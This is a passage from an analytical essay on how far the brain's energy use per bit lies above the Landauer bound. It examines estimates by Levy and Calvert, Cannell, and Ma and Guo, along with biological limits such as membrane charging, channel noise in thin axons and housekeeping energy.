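The 10^8-fold gap that Levy and Calvert report depends on what they count as a neuron's computation. They define computation as adding up inputs until the neuron reaches the threshold for a spike. The time since the neuron's last spike represents the result, because stronger input brings the neuron to threshold sooner. They class sending the spike along the axon and releasing transmitter at the far end as communication.

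The preprint of *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* reports that, of the 20 watts of glucose the brain consumes, computation in the cortex gets only 0.1 watts in the form of ATP, and long-distance communication gets 3.5 watts. Much of the remainder goes to other parts of the brain, to the upkeep of cells, and to heat that cells lose while turning glucose into ATP.

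We can roughly check the published gap from these figures. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 0.1 watts gives each of them 6 × 10^-12 joules a second for computing. In the first version of the paper, Levy and Calvert estimated that a neuron produces more than 7 bits a second. At 7 bits a second, each bit takes about 9 × 10^-13 joules, or 3 × 10^8 times the bound, which is within a factor of three of the published gap. If we include the energy for communication, the gap grows 36-fold, to about 10^10. We probably should include it when comparing a brain with a machine, because a neuron's computation is useless unless the neuron sends the result.

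*Neural computation from first principles* (2016) sets out the idea behind Levy and Calvert's claim that this computation is nonetheless optimal under its constraints. A neuron estimates some quantity from its inputs, and the theory identifies the distribution of estimates that carries the most information when certain averages, such as the neuron's energy use, are fixed. The paper also expresses the hope that this method will reveal the ultimate limits on engineered neural computation, though it could do so only for machines that face the same constraints as neurons.

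The theory makes a prediction that Levy and Calvert could check, the number of synaptic signals a neuron should receive before it fires. A simplified version shows why the number depends on both kinds of energy use. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, note that the information from n signals grows only as ½ log₂ n, while the energy for receiving them grows in proportion to n. Let B be the energy per signal received, and A the energy that the neuron uses for communication each time it fires. Then

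bits per joule = ½ log₂ n / (A + Bn)

If A were zero, this would peak at about three signals. When firing uses a lot of energy, it is better to gather more information first, so the peak moves to a higher n. It reaches 2,000 when A is about seven times Bn. Levy and Calvert's more detailed formula also gives a best number of about 2,000, and they derive 2,500 from data on real neurons.

The agreement is good, but the peak is broad. In the simplified version, a neuron that fired after any number of signals between 1,000 and 5,000 would get at least 93% of the maximum bits per joule, and one that fired after only ten would still get about a third. The best number therefore gives only about three times as many bits per joule as a very poor one, so although a cortical neuron may well have the best possible number of inputs, this does almost nothing to close the hundred-million-fold gap to the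 physical minimum.

### Why the estimates run from 10^5 to 10^8

Laughlin's lower figure and Levy and Calvert's higher one are compatible because they measure energy per bit at different stages. Laughlin and colleagues counted the bits that pass through one synapse, while Levy and Calvert counted the bits that a neuron produces after combining thousands of synaptic signals. If a neuron combines 2,500 signals into a 7-bit result, and each signal uses 10^4 molecules of ATP (Laughlin's figure for one bit), the neuron uses about 3.6 million molecules per bit of output. That is about 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

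Counting only the output gives a lower physical minimum than applies to most machines doing the same job. The Landauer bound applies to discarded information, and a neuron discards most of the information it receives. If 10,000 inputs each bring 7 bits a second and only 7 bits a second leave, the neuron erases almost 70,000 bits a second. The minimum for that is 10,000 times higher than the minimum for the output alone, which reduces the gap for computation from 3 × 10^8 to about 3 × 10^4.

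That smaller figure understates the gap. Real inputs overlap in what they convey, so a neuron receives fewer than 70,000 distinct bits. A different machine might also reach the same result from fewer inputs. But the calculation shows that much of the disagreement about the gap comes from different views of which parts of the brain's method belong to the task.

### A single step near the thermal limit

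Levy, Berger and Fleidervish had tried to explain the gap differently. They expected natural selection to have optimized such basic processes, and called the distance from the Landauer bound "one glaring failure facing the energy-efficient hypothesis".

Levy and colleagues first calculated how far a neuron is from the thermodynamic minimum. A neuron's membrane stores charge like a capacitor, with a capacitance of about 300 picofarads. Moving its voltage from −66 millivolts to the firing threshold of −50 takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, the energy per bit is about 17 million times the minimum. This calculation leaves out inhibition and leaks, which work against the inputs. They estimated that including these would raise the figure about a hundredfold, to more than 10^9.

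They then looked for a step that runs close to the limit. If 5,000 signals together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes 3.2 microvolts on average. Random thermal motion makes the voltage of a 300-picofarad capacitor fluctuate by about 3.8 microvolts, so the average signal is no larger than the noise. They also examined the sodium channels that start a spike, which contain charged segments that shift when the voltage changes. They argued that just below the threshold, the last few synaptic signals supply barely enough energy to shift the last segment needed, and that this final step uses close to kT ln 2 per bit. They defined computation as adding up activated channels, and classed 99.998% of the energy as communication within the neuron.

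The comparison with thermal noise is correct but is a poor guide to energy use. About 6,000 ions must cross the membrane to change the voltage across its 300 picofarads of capacitance by 3.2 microvolts. The sodium–potassium pump needs about 2,000 molecules of ATP to remove that many sodium ions, and the energy from that ATP is some 66,000 times the bound. A signal as small as the noise in volts can still use a great deal of energy because the membrane is so large.

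The final step may run near the bound, but a neuron can't take that step without the thousands of signals that bring it to threshold. Any process will seem efficient if we count only its efficient part and treat the rest as support. In later work with Calvert, Levy counted the charging of the membrane as computation, and the energy used for computation was again about 10^8 times the minimum.

### Cannell's higher minimum

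Cannell agrees that the brain uses far more than kT ln 2 per operation. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that this limit is the wrong standard because no practical computer could erase bits with so little energy. He derives a higher minimum from the energy needed to switch reliably, do precise arithmetic and send signals along wires.

The brain may exceed the Landauer bound (kT ln 2 per bit) partly because it must compute reliably and quickly. Cannell puts the energy of a useful bit between 0.1 electronvolts, if some errors are tolerable, and 1 electronvolt, if they are not. At body temperature, this is 5 to 54 times the Landauer bound. Physicists agree that computing faster raises the minimum. *New understanding of how to delay energy cost limit*, from China's Southern University of Science and Technology, describes a proof that resetting a bit in a limited time takes more energy than the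 Landauer bound, whatever the memory cell is made of. But a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and single molecules can change state much faster, so the need for speed probably explains little of the brain's energy use. Reliability explains a factor of about 50 at most, and less if a careful device recovers the energy of its barriers, as DaemonicSigil argued.

Precision matters far more in Cannell's calculation. Critics asked how the brain could be near a limit when each synaptic signal moves thousands of transmitter molecules and ions. Cannell answers that the synapse needs that many to compute precisely. In his model, the number of ions that flow represents the result of the synapse's multiplication, and that number varies at random by roughly its square root. For 8-bit precision, the random variation must be no more than about 1/256 of the total, so the synapse needs around 256²,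 or 65,000, ions. Cannell's more careful estimate is 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, that takes 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, or about 5 × 10^5 times the Landauer bound.

A real synaptic signal uses 1.6 × 10^5 molecules of ATP, only about ten times Cannell's minimum. He notes that roughly 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission, and treats the match as support for his model.

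The match depends on the choice of 8 bits. Each bit fewer cuts the required number of ions by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, at about 5 bits. At that precision a synapse would need only about 1,600 ions, and a real one would use 64 times as many as necessary. He replies that the most precise synapses dominate the average energy, because energy rises so steeply with precision. This is reasonable if enough synapses are that precise. However, a synapse with a precisely stored strength may still transmit imprecisely. Many synapses in the cortex often release no transmitter when a spike arrives, so a single signal from one of them can't deliver an 8-bit product.

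The steep rise also comes from calculating with analogue circuits, which need four times as many carriers for each extra bit. A digital circuit represents 8 bits with eight switches, and the number of components it needs to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Cannell places the crossover between the two near 8 bits, so switching to digital circuits would save little at that precision. The minimum of 100,000 ions is therefore a fair estimate for an analogue device that multiplies in one step, but not for every way of recognising a face.

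For the third requirement, Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. A bit passes from tile to tile, and each transfer uses at least one minimal unit of energy. This comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 electronvolt per tile, and about 10 femtojoules at 0.1 electronvolts. His figures imply that the brain contains around a million kilometres of wiring, which would need between 0.1 and 1 watt to carry about 10 bits a second. He estimates that synaptic computation also needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. Together these put the minimum within about a factor of ten, or somewhat more, of the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

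He supports this by comparing the brain to graphics chips. A modern chip uses about 300 watts to perform about as many operations per second as he attributes to the brain, and he thinks it is within a factor of 10 to 100 of its practical limit. A brain that does the same work with 10 watts must then be closer still. The argument assumes that a synaptic signal does as much computation as one of the chip's arithmetic operations. It also relies on his estimate of the chip's limit, which again comes largely from his model of wires.

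### Is a wire a chain of bit erasures?

Physicists and engineers attacked the essay's wire model more than any other part of it in 2023. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes a summary by Steven Byrnes, who rejected the picture of tiles altogether.

If one memory cell's value overwrites its neighbour's, the four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) become two (00 and 11), and the Landauer bound applies. Byrnes asked whether anything similar happens in a metal wire a tenth of a millimetre long. A signal crosses the wire in under a trillionth of a second, while the voltage at one end takes about 100 trillionths of a second to rise, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring sections of the wire never hold different values, so none overwrites another, and the reason for applying the Landauer bound is absent.

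Byrnes argued that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length fully determine its electrical behaviour. Cannell's model relies instead on the wavelength of the electrons in the metal. Byrnes was also sceptical of Cannell's claim that noise builds up at every nanometre, and wanted to see it derived from the standard formulas for electrical noise.

Those formulas explain why Cannell's estimate agrees with real chips even though his model is probably wrong. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so charging a millimetre of it to 1 volt takes roughly 100 femtojoules, close to his figure. But the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts the same wire would need only about 1 femtojoule, which is below his minimum of 10. Thermal noise in the wire would be about 0.14 millivolts, too small to prevent this.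 Engineers use higher voltages because of the transistors, interference from neighbouring wires and the need for speed.

Another contestant, Ege Erdil, suggested looking for a real cable that beats the proposed minimum, and spxtr did the calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal enters at a frequency of 5 gigahertz, about nine-tenths of it turns to heat on the way. The rest could still carry 160 billion bits a second, according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. This gives spxtr's figure of 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's minimum. Making the noise ten to a hundred times greater would raise the figure only to about 0.07.

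Weaker signals dissipate even less heat per bit, because the heat falls faster than the capacity. By the same formula, the heat for the entire 100 metres approaches roughly a dozen times kT ln 2 per bit as the signal becomes very faint. The equipment at each end would use a lot of power for a very low data rate, and decoding so faint a signal would take energy too. But the cable contains 10^11 of Cannell's tiles, and if each one had to dissipate even a single kT, the heat per bit could not be nearly this low.

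Cannell had allowed for part of this in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, where he wrote that wire tiles can be reversible, and so escape his minimum, but only with enormous sacrifices in size or speed. That makes the wire minimum a claim about engineering, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

The contest's organiser came to doubt the tile model and wanted Cannell to submit it to peer review. This change of mind is weak evidence by itself, since the organiser chose the winners for novel arguments and called the judgement a layman's. Byrnes's argument and spxtr's calculation are stronger evidence, and anyone who knows the standard formulas can check them.

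Channels along an axon keep re-creating a spike as it travels, and each stretch of membrane must recharge afterwards. In that respect an axon, unlike a metal wire, resembles a chain of separate energy-using steps. In many axons the spike jumps between gaps in a fatty sheath, and these steps are much longer than a nanometre. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989 that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. That is about 1.7 million times the Landauer bound for one step.

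Cannell is right that a fast, reliable machine that erases bits as it goes will use more than kT ln 2 for each bit, that an analogue device needs many carriers for a precise result, and that moving information can use more energy than processing it. Levy and Calvert's 35-fold ratio supports the last point, although they reached it by a quite different method. These points make 10^8 a poor measure of how much energy a practical machine could save. They don't show that the brain is within a factor of ten of a physical limit, because that conclusion requires both the wire minimum and the assumption that thinking needs high-precision multiplication at the synapses.

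### Two calculations that put the brain at the bound

Some researchers claim that the brain reaches the Landauer bound. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts the quantum tunnelling of a single proton in the voltage-sensing part of an ion channel as one logical operation. It estimates more than 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second in the cortex and concludes that the cortex computes at the bound. At kT ln 2 each, that many operations would use about 3.6 watts, which happens to be all the power that Levy and Calvert assign to computation and communication in the cortex. None of that power would be left for pumping ions, although ion currents amplify each operation in the 2020 paper's model, and those currents use most of a neuron's signalling energy.

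In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) calculate that the brain uses 1.26 times the Landauer minimum, an efficiency of 79%. They write that its efficiency has almost reached the limit after a long period of evolution. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports that the work has since appeared in *National Science Review* with the same figures. If Ma and Guo were right, step 5 of the evolutionary argument would be true.

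Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons, which they call neural spheres, and found that the groups settle into repeating patterns of electrical activity. They propose that the brain stores information in these patterns. From a model of the whole brain, they estimate that it performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. They assume that each operation erases 128 bits, twice the length of a number in a computer's double-precision format. The minimum power is then

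2.97 × 10^-21 joules × 6.24 × 10^18 per second × 128 = 2.37 watts

They compare this with about 3 watts, an estimate of what the brain uses for computing and communication. The 3 watts come from measurements, but the 2.37 depends entirely on the two assumed numbers, and other plausible values change it enormously. The last two rows of the table use Meier's figures of 10^15 synapses, each receiving about one signal a second, and count each signal as one operation.

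| Operations per second | Bits erased by each | Minimum power | 3 watts relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.37 watts | 1.26 times |
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 1 | 0.019 watts | 160 times |
| 10^15 | 128 | 0.00038 watts | 8,000 times |
| 10^15 | 1 | 0.000003 watts | 1,000,000 times |

The number of operations is itself an upper estimate. Ma and Guo derive it from the brain's storage capacity, which they estimate by counting the different patterns that groups of neurons could produce. Assuming that neurons can distinguish smaller differences in timing raises the count, and their highest estimate is 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They then assume that the brain works through its whole memory in every cycle of activity, and convert the total into arithmetic operations. Their figures imply 20 cycles a second. Their conservative estimate of storage is about 900 times smaller. With that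 estimate in the same formula, the brain would use more than a thousand times the minimum energy.

Ma and Guo consider 2.37 watts close enough to 3 watts to support their model. But the Landauer bound can only rule out models that erase too many bits for the available power. A model with a thousandth as many operations would pass the same test, and would put the brain a thousand times further from the bound.

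We can also test the claim against the brain's supply of ATP. Three watts corresponds to about 3 × 10^19 ATP molecules a second. In the model, the brain erases 8 × 10^20 bits a second, or 26 bits for every molecule. At that rate, a single signal at a synapse, which uses 1.6 × 10^5 molecules, would have to erase about four million bits. No known mechanism in a synapse does this, and Ma and Guo don't propose one.

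## Which of the brain's limits come from cells and ions rather than from physics?

By most estimates, neurons use at least 100,000 times as much energy per bit as the Landauer bound requires. To find the source of the excess, we can ask whether each limit on the brain would remain if another material did the same job. Any working machine has to get rid of heat, so that limit comes from physics. Other limits come from the properties of membranes and proteins, and some arise only because a brain has to grow and stay alive. In several cases, a physical law applies to every machine, but the material determines how much energy the machine needs to satisfy it.

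### Charging a membrane

A spike changes the voltage across a membrane, and the cell has to move charge to do this. The least charge it can move is

Q = C × ΔV

where ΔV is the change in voltage and C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* works through an example for a cell with a capacitance of 150 picofarads. Raising its voltage by 100 millivolts takes about 94 million sodium ions. The sodium–potassium pump removes three per molecule of ATP, so it needs at least 31 million molecules to undo the spike. That is about a billion times the Landauer bound.

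The paper then multiplies the number of ions by four to allow for overlap between the sodium and potassium currents. According to *Synapses*, early energy budgets relied on squid giant axons, which waste more energy through this overlap than vertebrate axons do. A 2025 review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only 25% above the theoretical minimum, in line with the recordings from rat axons. Better-timed channels could therefore save very little more. To use much less energy per spike, a neuron would need a smaller capacitance or a smaller change in voltage.

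The capacitance depends on the membrane, a fatty film about 5 nanometres thick with a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre. A thicker insulator would store less charge at the same voltage. In *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance*, researchers used an electrode to make neurons behave as if their capacitance had changed. With a larger capacitance, the spikes reached a lower voltage but still needed more charge. Animals can alter capacitance to some extent. The fatty sheath around many axons lowers it by adding layers of insulation, and the mesh of molecules around some fast-firing neurons may lower it too.

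Any wire needs charge to change its voltage, so biology affects only how much charge it needs. A millimetre of axon 0.3 micrometres wide has a capacitance of about 9 picofarads. If sodium entry is 1.3 times the minimum, one spike uses about 2.5 million ATP molecules per millimetre, or 250 femtojoules. A typical chip wire charged to 1 volt uses roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre. By this measure, ions and membranes make the brain only slightly less efficient than present-day chips, which supports Cannell's view that the two technologies are in a similar range. But chip wires use far more energy than the physical minimum, as the calculation for the coaxial cable showed.

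Membranes also leak, and part of the leak is useful. Laughlin's *Energy and the Designs of Brains* gives typical resistances of 10^11 ohms for an open channel and 10^9 ohms for the cell's membrane. With a driving voltage of 0.1 volts, one open channel changes the cell's voltage by about a millivolt. The time this voltage takes to settle is proportional to the membrane's resistance times its capacitance, so a leakier membrane responds faster. But each channel then has less effect, so the cell has to open more of them and pump more ions back.

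Small energy savings may still be possible within this design. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* reports that some human neurons rest at a voltage closer to zero than the same cells in rodents, which should reduce the work of pumping ions. This saving is an inference from the voltages, and a direct measurement of energy use would be more convincing.

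### Slow conduction

Spikes travel at up to about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires travel at roughly half the speed of light. Copper conducts electricity about 60 million times better than the salty fluid inside an axon. Current in the axon fades within a short distance, and ion channels further along have to open to renew the signal. Each channel takes time to open because a protein has to change shape. The axon's fluid, membrane and proteins therefore keep spikes far below the speed of light, which is the physical limit for any machine.

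Sending a signal faster along an axon takes more energy. In an axon without a myelin sheath, speed rises roughly with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes an axon about four times as wide, with four times as much membrane to charge. A sheath gives more speed for the energy used, although other cells have to build and maintain it.

Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency* that the fastest spikes travel about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, roughly the shortest interval between two spikes, and that electrical signals travel about the same distance in one cycle of a computer's clock. In both brains and computers, then, the wires suit the speed of the other parts. Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to its energy budget. But he also calculates that a digital circuit running at the brain's low voltages could switch about a thousand times faster than neurons fire, so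 low voltage doesn't force a machine to be as slow as a neuron.

### The energy in one ATP molecule

A cell gets its energy from ATP in fixed amounts, each about 30 times the Landauer bound. A process that needs less energy than one ATP molecule supplies may waste the rest. This limit comes from the chemistry that animals inherited, since nothing in physics requires a machine to use energy in units of this size.

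The fixed amount of energy in each ATP molecule explains little of the brain's energy use. In a typical neuron, the sodium–potassium pump puts about 70% of that energy into moving ions and wastes the rest. Other pumps divide the energy more finely. One that moves protons into the packets of transmitter at synapses uses three ATP molecules for every ten protons. A single synaptic signal uses about 160,000 ATP molecules, so the amount of energy in each one hardly matters.

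In practice, chips don't use energy in smaller units than cells do. An electron that falls through 1 volt gives up about 1.6 times as much energy as a molecule of ATP supplies. Cannell estimated that graphics chips in 2021 moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, which takes as much energy as several hundred molecules of ATP. That is far less than a synaptic signal uses, but many transistors have to switch for a chip to multiply two numbers.

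### Why axons can't be much thinner

A thinner axon has less membrane to charge and takes up less space, so a brain that conserves energy and space should have very thin ones. Many axons in the cortex are only about 0.3 micrometres wide. Ion channels limit how thin axons can be because they open and close at random. Voltage changes only the probability that a channel is open.

In an axon with many channels, these random events average out. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the fluctuations in current, relative to the average current, as

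√[(1 − p) / (Np)]

where N is the number of channels and p is the chance that each is open. Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 channels the current fluctuates by about 10% of its average, and with 100 channels it fluctuates by about 100%. A thin axon has fewer channels. It also offers current a narrower path of escape, so each open channel has a larger effect on the voltage.

Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, simulated axons between 0.025 and 3 micrometres wide, with ion channels that opened and closed at random. They used a simulation because very thin axons are hard to record from. Below about 0.1 micrometres, a single channel that happened to stay open long enough could set off a spike, and the axon fired more than five times a second with no input. Doubling or halving channel density made little difference. The thinnest axons anatomists had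 found were also about 0.1 micrometres wide.

Faisal, John White and Laughlin published a fuller study in 2005, *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring*. They simulated axons from the squid and the mammalian cortex, using newer single-channel measurements and a more realistic model of a channel's closed states. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes their result that false spikes become noticeable, at more than one every 50 seconds, in axons thinner than 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. Their frequency rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner, and communication breaks down below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres.

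Real axons come close to this limit. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) give an average width of 0.2 micrometres for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and a range of 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres for some pain fibres. They also found that noise does harm well before an axon is thin enough to be useless. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide, few spikes failed to arrive, but their timing became less precise as they travelled, and the information in each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6 over 2 millimetres. As axons get thinner, the brain therefore saves energy and space but gradually loses information, until false spikes make the axons unusable.

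This is good evidence that selection pushed axons close to a real limit, but that limit applies to axons that use the channels animals have. The random motion that opens a channel comes from heat and occurs in every material. But how much one opening disturbs the axon depends on how much current the channel passes and how long it stays open, which are properties of the protein. Faisal and Laughlin allow for this when they say that noise must affect axons thinner than 0.5 micrometres "unless their ion channels and membrane properties are very different from known axons".

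The effect of temperature also shows how much the axon's reliability depends on its channel proteins. Laughlin reports that warming the simulated squid axon reduces its false spikes, even though thermal noise increases with temperature. Channels open and close faster when warm, so one that opens by chance probably has less time to charge the membrane. Warming by 30 degrees raises the absolute temperature by only about a tenth, and the change in the proteins' behaviour outweighs the added noise.

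Axons could be thinner if each channel passed less current. Known channels in axons have an average conductance of about 20 picosiemens. The voltage change from one open channel is roughly proportional to its conductance divided by the 1.5th power of the axon's diameter. By this rough estimate, a channel that passed a tenth as much current would cause the same disturbance in an axon about 4.6 times thinner, which would lower the minimum diameter from 0.1 micrometres to about 0.02.

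Other limits would then apply, most of them also biological. A microtubule, a protein tube along which cells transport materials, is about 0.025 micrometres wide and wouldn't fit. *Electrophysiology in nanoscale* reports that in very small compartments, the current through as few as two channels can change ion concentrations. Cell bodies have limits too. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* found that simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres across fire more than ten false spikes a second, and that compartments this small may not have room for the mitochondria (which make most of a cell's ATP) needed to power their spikes.

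Even without any of these obstacles, an axon 4.6 times thinner would use only about 4.6 times less energy per millimetre. The minimum width of axons is the clearest case of the brain reaching a limit, but it accounts for very little of a 100,000-fold or larger gap.

### A sensor near a physical limit

There is a stronger case for a physical limit in the way channels detect voltage. A channel responds to the charge around it, which comes from individual ions in constant random motion. Betancourt and Machta (2026), in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, calculated how accurately a sensor can judge the voltage by measuring nearby charge. The error shrinks with the square root of the time spent measuring:

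δV ≈ V₀ / √(t/τ)

Here t is the measuring time, τ is about a nanosecond (the time that stray charge in salty water takes to disperse) and V₀ is 180 to 900 millivolts, depending on the width of the sensor. After 10 microseconds, the error falls to about 2 to 9 millivolts. Real sodium channels respond to 10-millivolt changes within a few hundred microseconds, and those in the gaps of sheathed axons probably respond in less than 10 microseconds. Betancourt and Machta conclude that channels work within about a factor of ten of the limit.

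This result supports step 5 more strongly than the work on axons does, because thermal noise enters the calculation directly, and the calculation assumes little about biology beyond the sensor's size, its salty surroundings and the membrane's capacitance. But Betancourt and Machta's limit applies to a sensor that measures nearby charge, and they can't rule out that a different kind, such as a charged plate that moves within the membrane, would be less affected by noise.

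The limit also concerns accuracy and speed, so a channel could reach it even in a neuron that wastes energy. Betancourt and Machta's figures suggest that spikes don't need to be as large as 100 millivolts to be detected over thermal noise. A cell that could measure the charge over its whole surface would detect a slow change of about 0.25 millivolts within 10 microseconds, and a moderate number of channels spread over the membrane could do nearly as well. A 1-millivolt signal would need only a hundredth as many ions as a spike. Brains use such small signals over short distances, but in a long axon they would die away, because known channels need a larger voltage change before enough of them open to renew the signal.

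### Energy used between signals

Engl and Attwell (2015) estimate in *Non-signalling energy use in the brain* that just under half of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling. Laughlin's energy budget for rodent grey matter assigned 25% to maintenance and 10% to keeping neurons and their supporting cells at resting voltage. That budget added up estimates for separate processes and may have left some processes out.

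Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, tried to find out which tasks other than signalling use the brain's energy. They measured oxygen use in living slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats and added drugs that each stopped one process. Cells continually take apart and rebuild the protein filaments that give them their shape. Stopping this for actin, the thinner kind, reduced oxygen use by 25%, and stopping it for microtubules by 22%. Blocking the production of lipids and proteins together reduced it by 18%, nearly all of it from lipids, the fatty molecules in membranes.

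The figure for actin is surprisingly high compared with one earlier model's estimate of less than 1% of the brain's energy, though an experiment on cultured neurons gave an estimate of half. Blocking the sodium–potassium pump in slices without calcium reduced oxygen use by another 50%. The reductions add up to about 115%, so they can't all be separate shares of the same energy budget. The slices did almost no signalling and came from growing animals, so these processes probably use a smaller share of the energy in a working adult brain.

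Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden*, found another use of energy at rest. At a synapse, a pump creates the proton gradient that powers the loading of transmitter into packets called vesicles. In cultured neurons, protons kept leaking out of full, idle vesicles, and replacing them took up to 44% of the energy that a resting nerve terminal used. The protons leaked through the protein that loads the transmitter. When the researchers suppressed that protein, the terminals used about a third less ATP and coped better without fuel.

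Pulido and Ryan infer that idle vesicles use a substantial share of the whole brain's energy, but their measurements suggest a smaller share. They estimate that a resting terminal uses about 3,100 molecules of ATP a second. At that rate, the terminals of 86 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each would use about 0.2 watts in total, or 1% of the brain's power. The energy used to offset the vesicles' leak may matter more to each terminal, which stores little ATP and has to make it on demand.

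The brain is also active at rest. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's energy use. It also cites estimates that signalling uses 60–80% of the total, with a caution about that figure. Dividing the brain's full 20 watts by the work done on one task would therefore be misleading, because most of that energy would have gone to other activity anyway.

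Computers also use energy between operations. Transistors leak current, and common kinds of memory have to rewrite their contents many times a second because the stored charge drains away. But a finished chip doesn't rebuild its own structure, so most of the brain's housekeeping is needed only because the brain is living tissue. Housekeeping can't explain much of the gap between the brain and the physical limits, because eliminating it would only cut the brain's energy use by about half.

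### Growth, repair and rewiring

A brain has to build itself, starting from a single cell and using materials that cells can make at body temperature, whereas a factory builds a chip before anyone switches it on. Axons find their way by growing through living tissue, and a developing brain makes many more synapses than it keeps. These requirements rule out metal wires in practice and restrict where neurons and axons can go. Any organism that develops from an embryo faces similar limits, but the laws of physics don't require a computer to develop that way.

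Some of this apparent waste is useful, as defenders of the brain's efficiency rightly say. A neuron may have to last eighty years or more, much longer than any of its proteins. The constant rebuilding of actin that used so much oxygen in the rat slices also lets synapses change shape, which is part of how brains store memories. If a mutation stopped the rebuilding, the brain would process more bits per joule for a while, but it would then struggle to learn or repair itself. Bits per joule measures how much information passes through a circuit for the energy used, but it doesn't measure the brain's ability to change that circuit later.

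Robustness also takes energy. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulations, an axon 0.1 micrometres wide could conduct spikes once it had about 2 to 4 sodium channels per square micrometre, but they gave their simulated squid axons 60. The extra channels speed up the spike and let the axon keep working even if many fail. Some of these channels would look wasteful in a test of energy efficiency that ignored failures.

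Whether a fair comparison should include these benefits depends on the task. Repair is irrelevant to recognising a leopard once, but a machine that has to recognise leopards for decades while learning about new animals must learn as it works, and we should count the energy for building and replacing it. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey of neuroscience and brain-inspired computing, list lifelong learning without the loss of earlier knowledge among the main unsolved problems for AI. Present machines therefore don't do the brain's whole job. The physical minimum for that job must be higher than for recognising one leopard, but nobody has calculated how much higher. Upkeep takes only about half of the energy the brain uses at present.

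### Blood and heat

Neurons need a steady supply of blood and can tolerate little shortfall. Pulido and Ryan note that a fall in blood glucose to about half its normal level severely affects the brain. Blood vessels also take up room, which pushes neurons apart and lengthens their axons. Computers get their power through wires, so this limit is specific to animals.

Removing heat is a problem for every machine. Cannell uses it to explain why the brain isn't smaller. He starts with a brain that gives off 10 watts through a surface of 0.01 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, which is about the intensity of sunlight on the ground. An object that could lose heat only by radiating it would satisfy

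P/A = σT⁴

where P is its power, A its surface area, T its absolute temperature and σ a constant. This gives a temperature near the boiling point of water, so the brain needs active cooling. If the brain were a tenth as wide with the same power, the surface would shrink to a hundredth and the temperature would rise by the fourth root of 100, or 3.16 times, to about 1,180 kelvin. At a hundredth of the width it would reach about 3,750 kelvin.

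These temperatures are unrealistic because brains lose heat mainly to blood, as Wentworth's objection implied. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through an adult's brain each minute, and it has to warm by only about 0.4 degrees to carry away 20 watts. The brain needs this blood for oxygen anyway, so heat doesn't seem to be a tight limit on a brain of the present size.

Cannell's conclusion still holds for a much smaller brain made of the same tissue. If the brain were a tenth as wide, its volume would be a little over a millilitre, and the same blood flow would have to carry ten times that volume through it every second. There would be no room for the vessels, so the oxygen supply would fail along with the cooling.

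But the heat argument assumes that power stays the same, so it can't explain why the brain uses as much power as it does. Suppose a machine did the brain's work with a thousandth of the power and was a tenth as wide. Its surface would be a hundredth as large, so each square centimetre would carry only a tenth as much heat as the brain's does. Heat limits how tightly a designer can pack parts that use a given amount of power. The brain's temperature limit is also stricter than a chip's, because proteins stop working properly a few degrees above body temperature, while many chips can run at 80 degrees Celsius.

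### Which limits would bind an engineered computer?

Neuromorphic chips are a useful comparison because they imitate some of the brain's methods without using cells. They send brief pulses only when there is something to signal, and many of them keep memory next to the circuits that use it. Shankar and colleagues write that such hardware could improve energy efficiency by orders of magnitude, and describe several devices that might make silicon as efficient as a brain. They also list unsolved problems, including differences between devices meant to be identical, poor programming tools and the difficulty of building large systems. Such projections are much weaker evidence than a measurement of energy use on a task that a brain also performs.

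Cannell found in 2022 that the best analogue chips then planned would come close to his estimated minimum for a synapse only when they calculated with less than 4 bits of precision. This suggests that analogue computing is difficult in any material, but the comparison doesn't cover digital or reversible machines.

The table sorts the limits by where they come from. "Mixed" means a physical law applies to every machine but biology sets the size of the effect.

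| Limit on the brain | Kind | Would it bind an engineered computer? |
|---|---|---|
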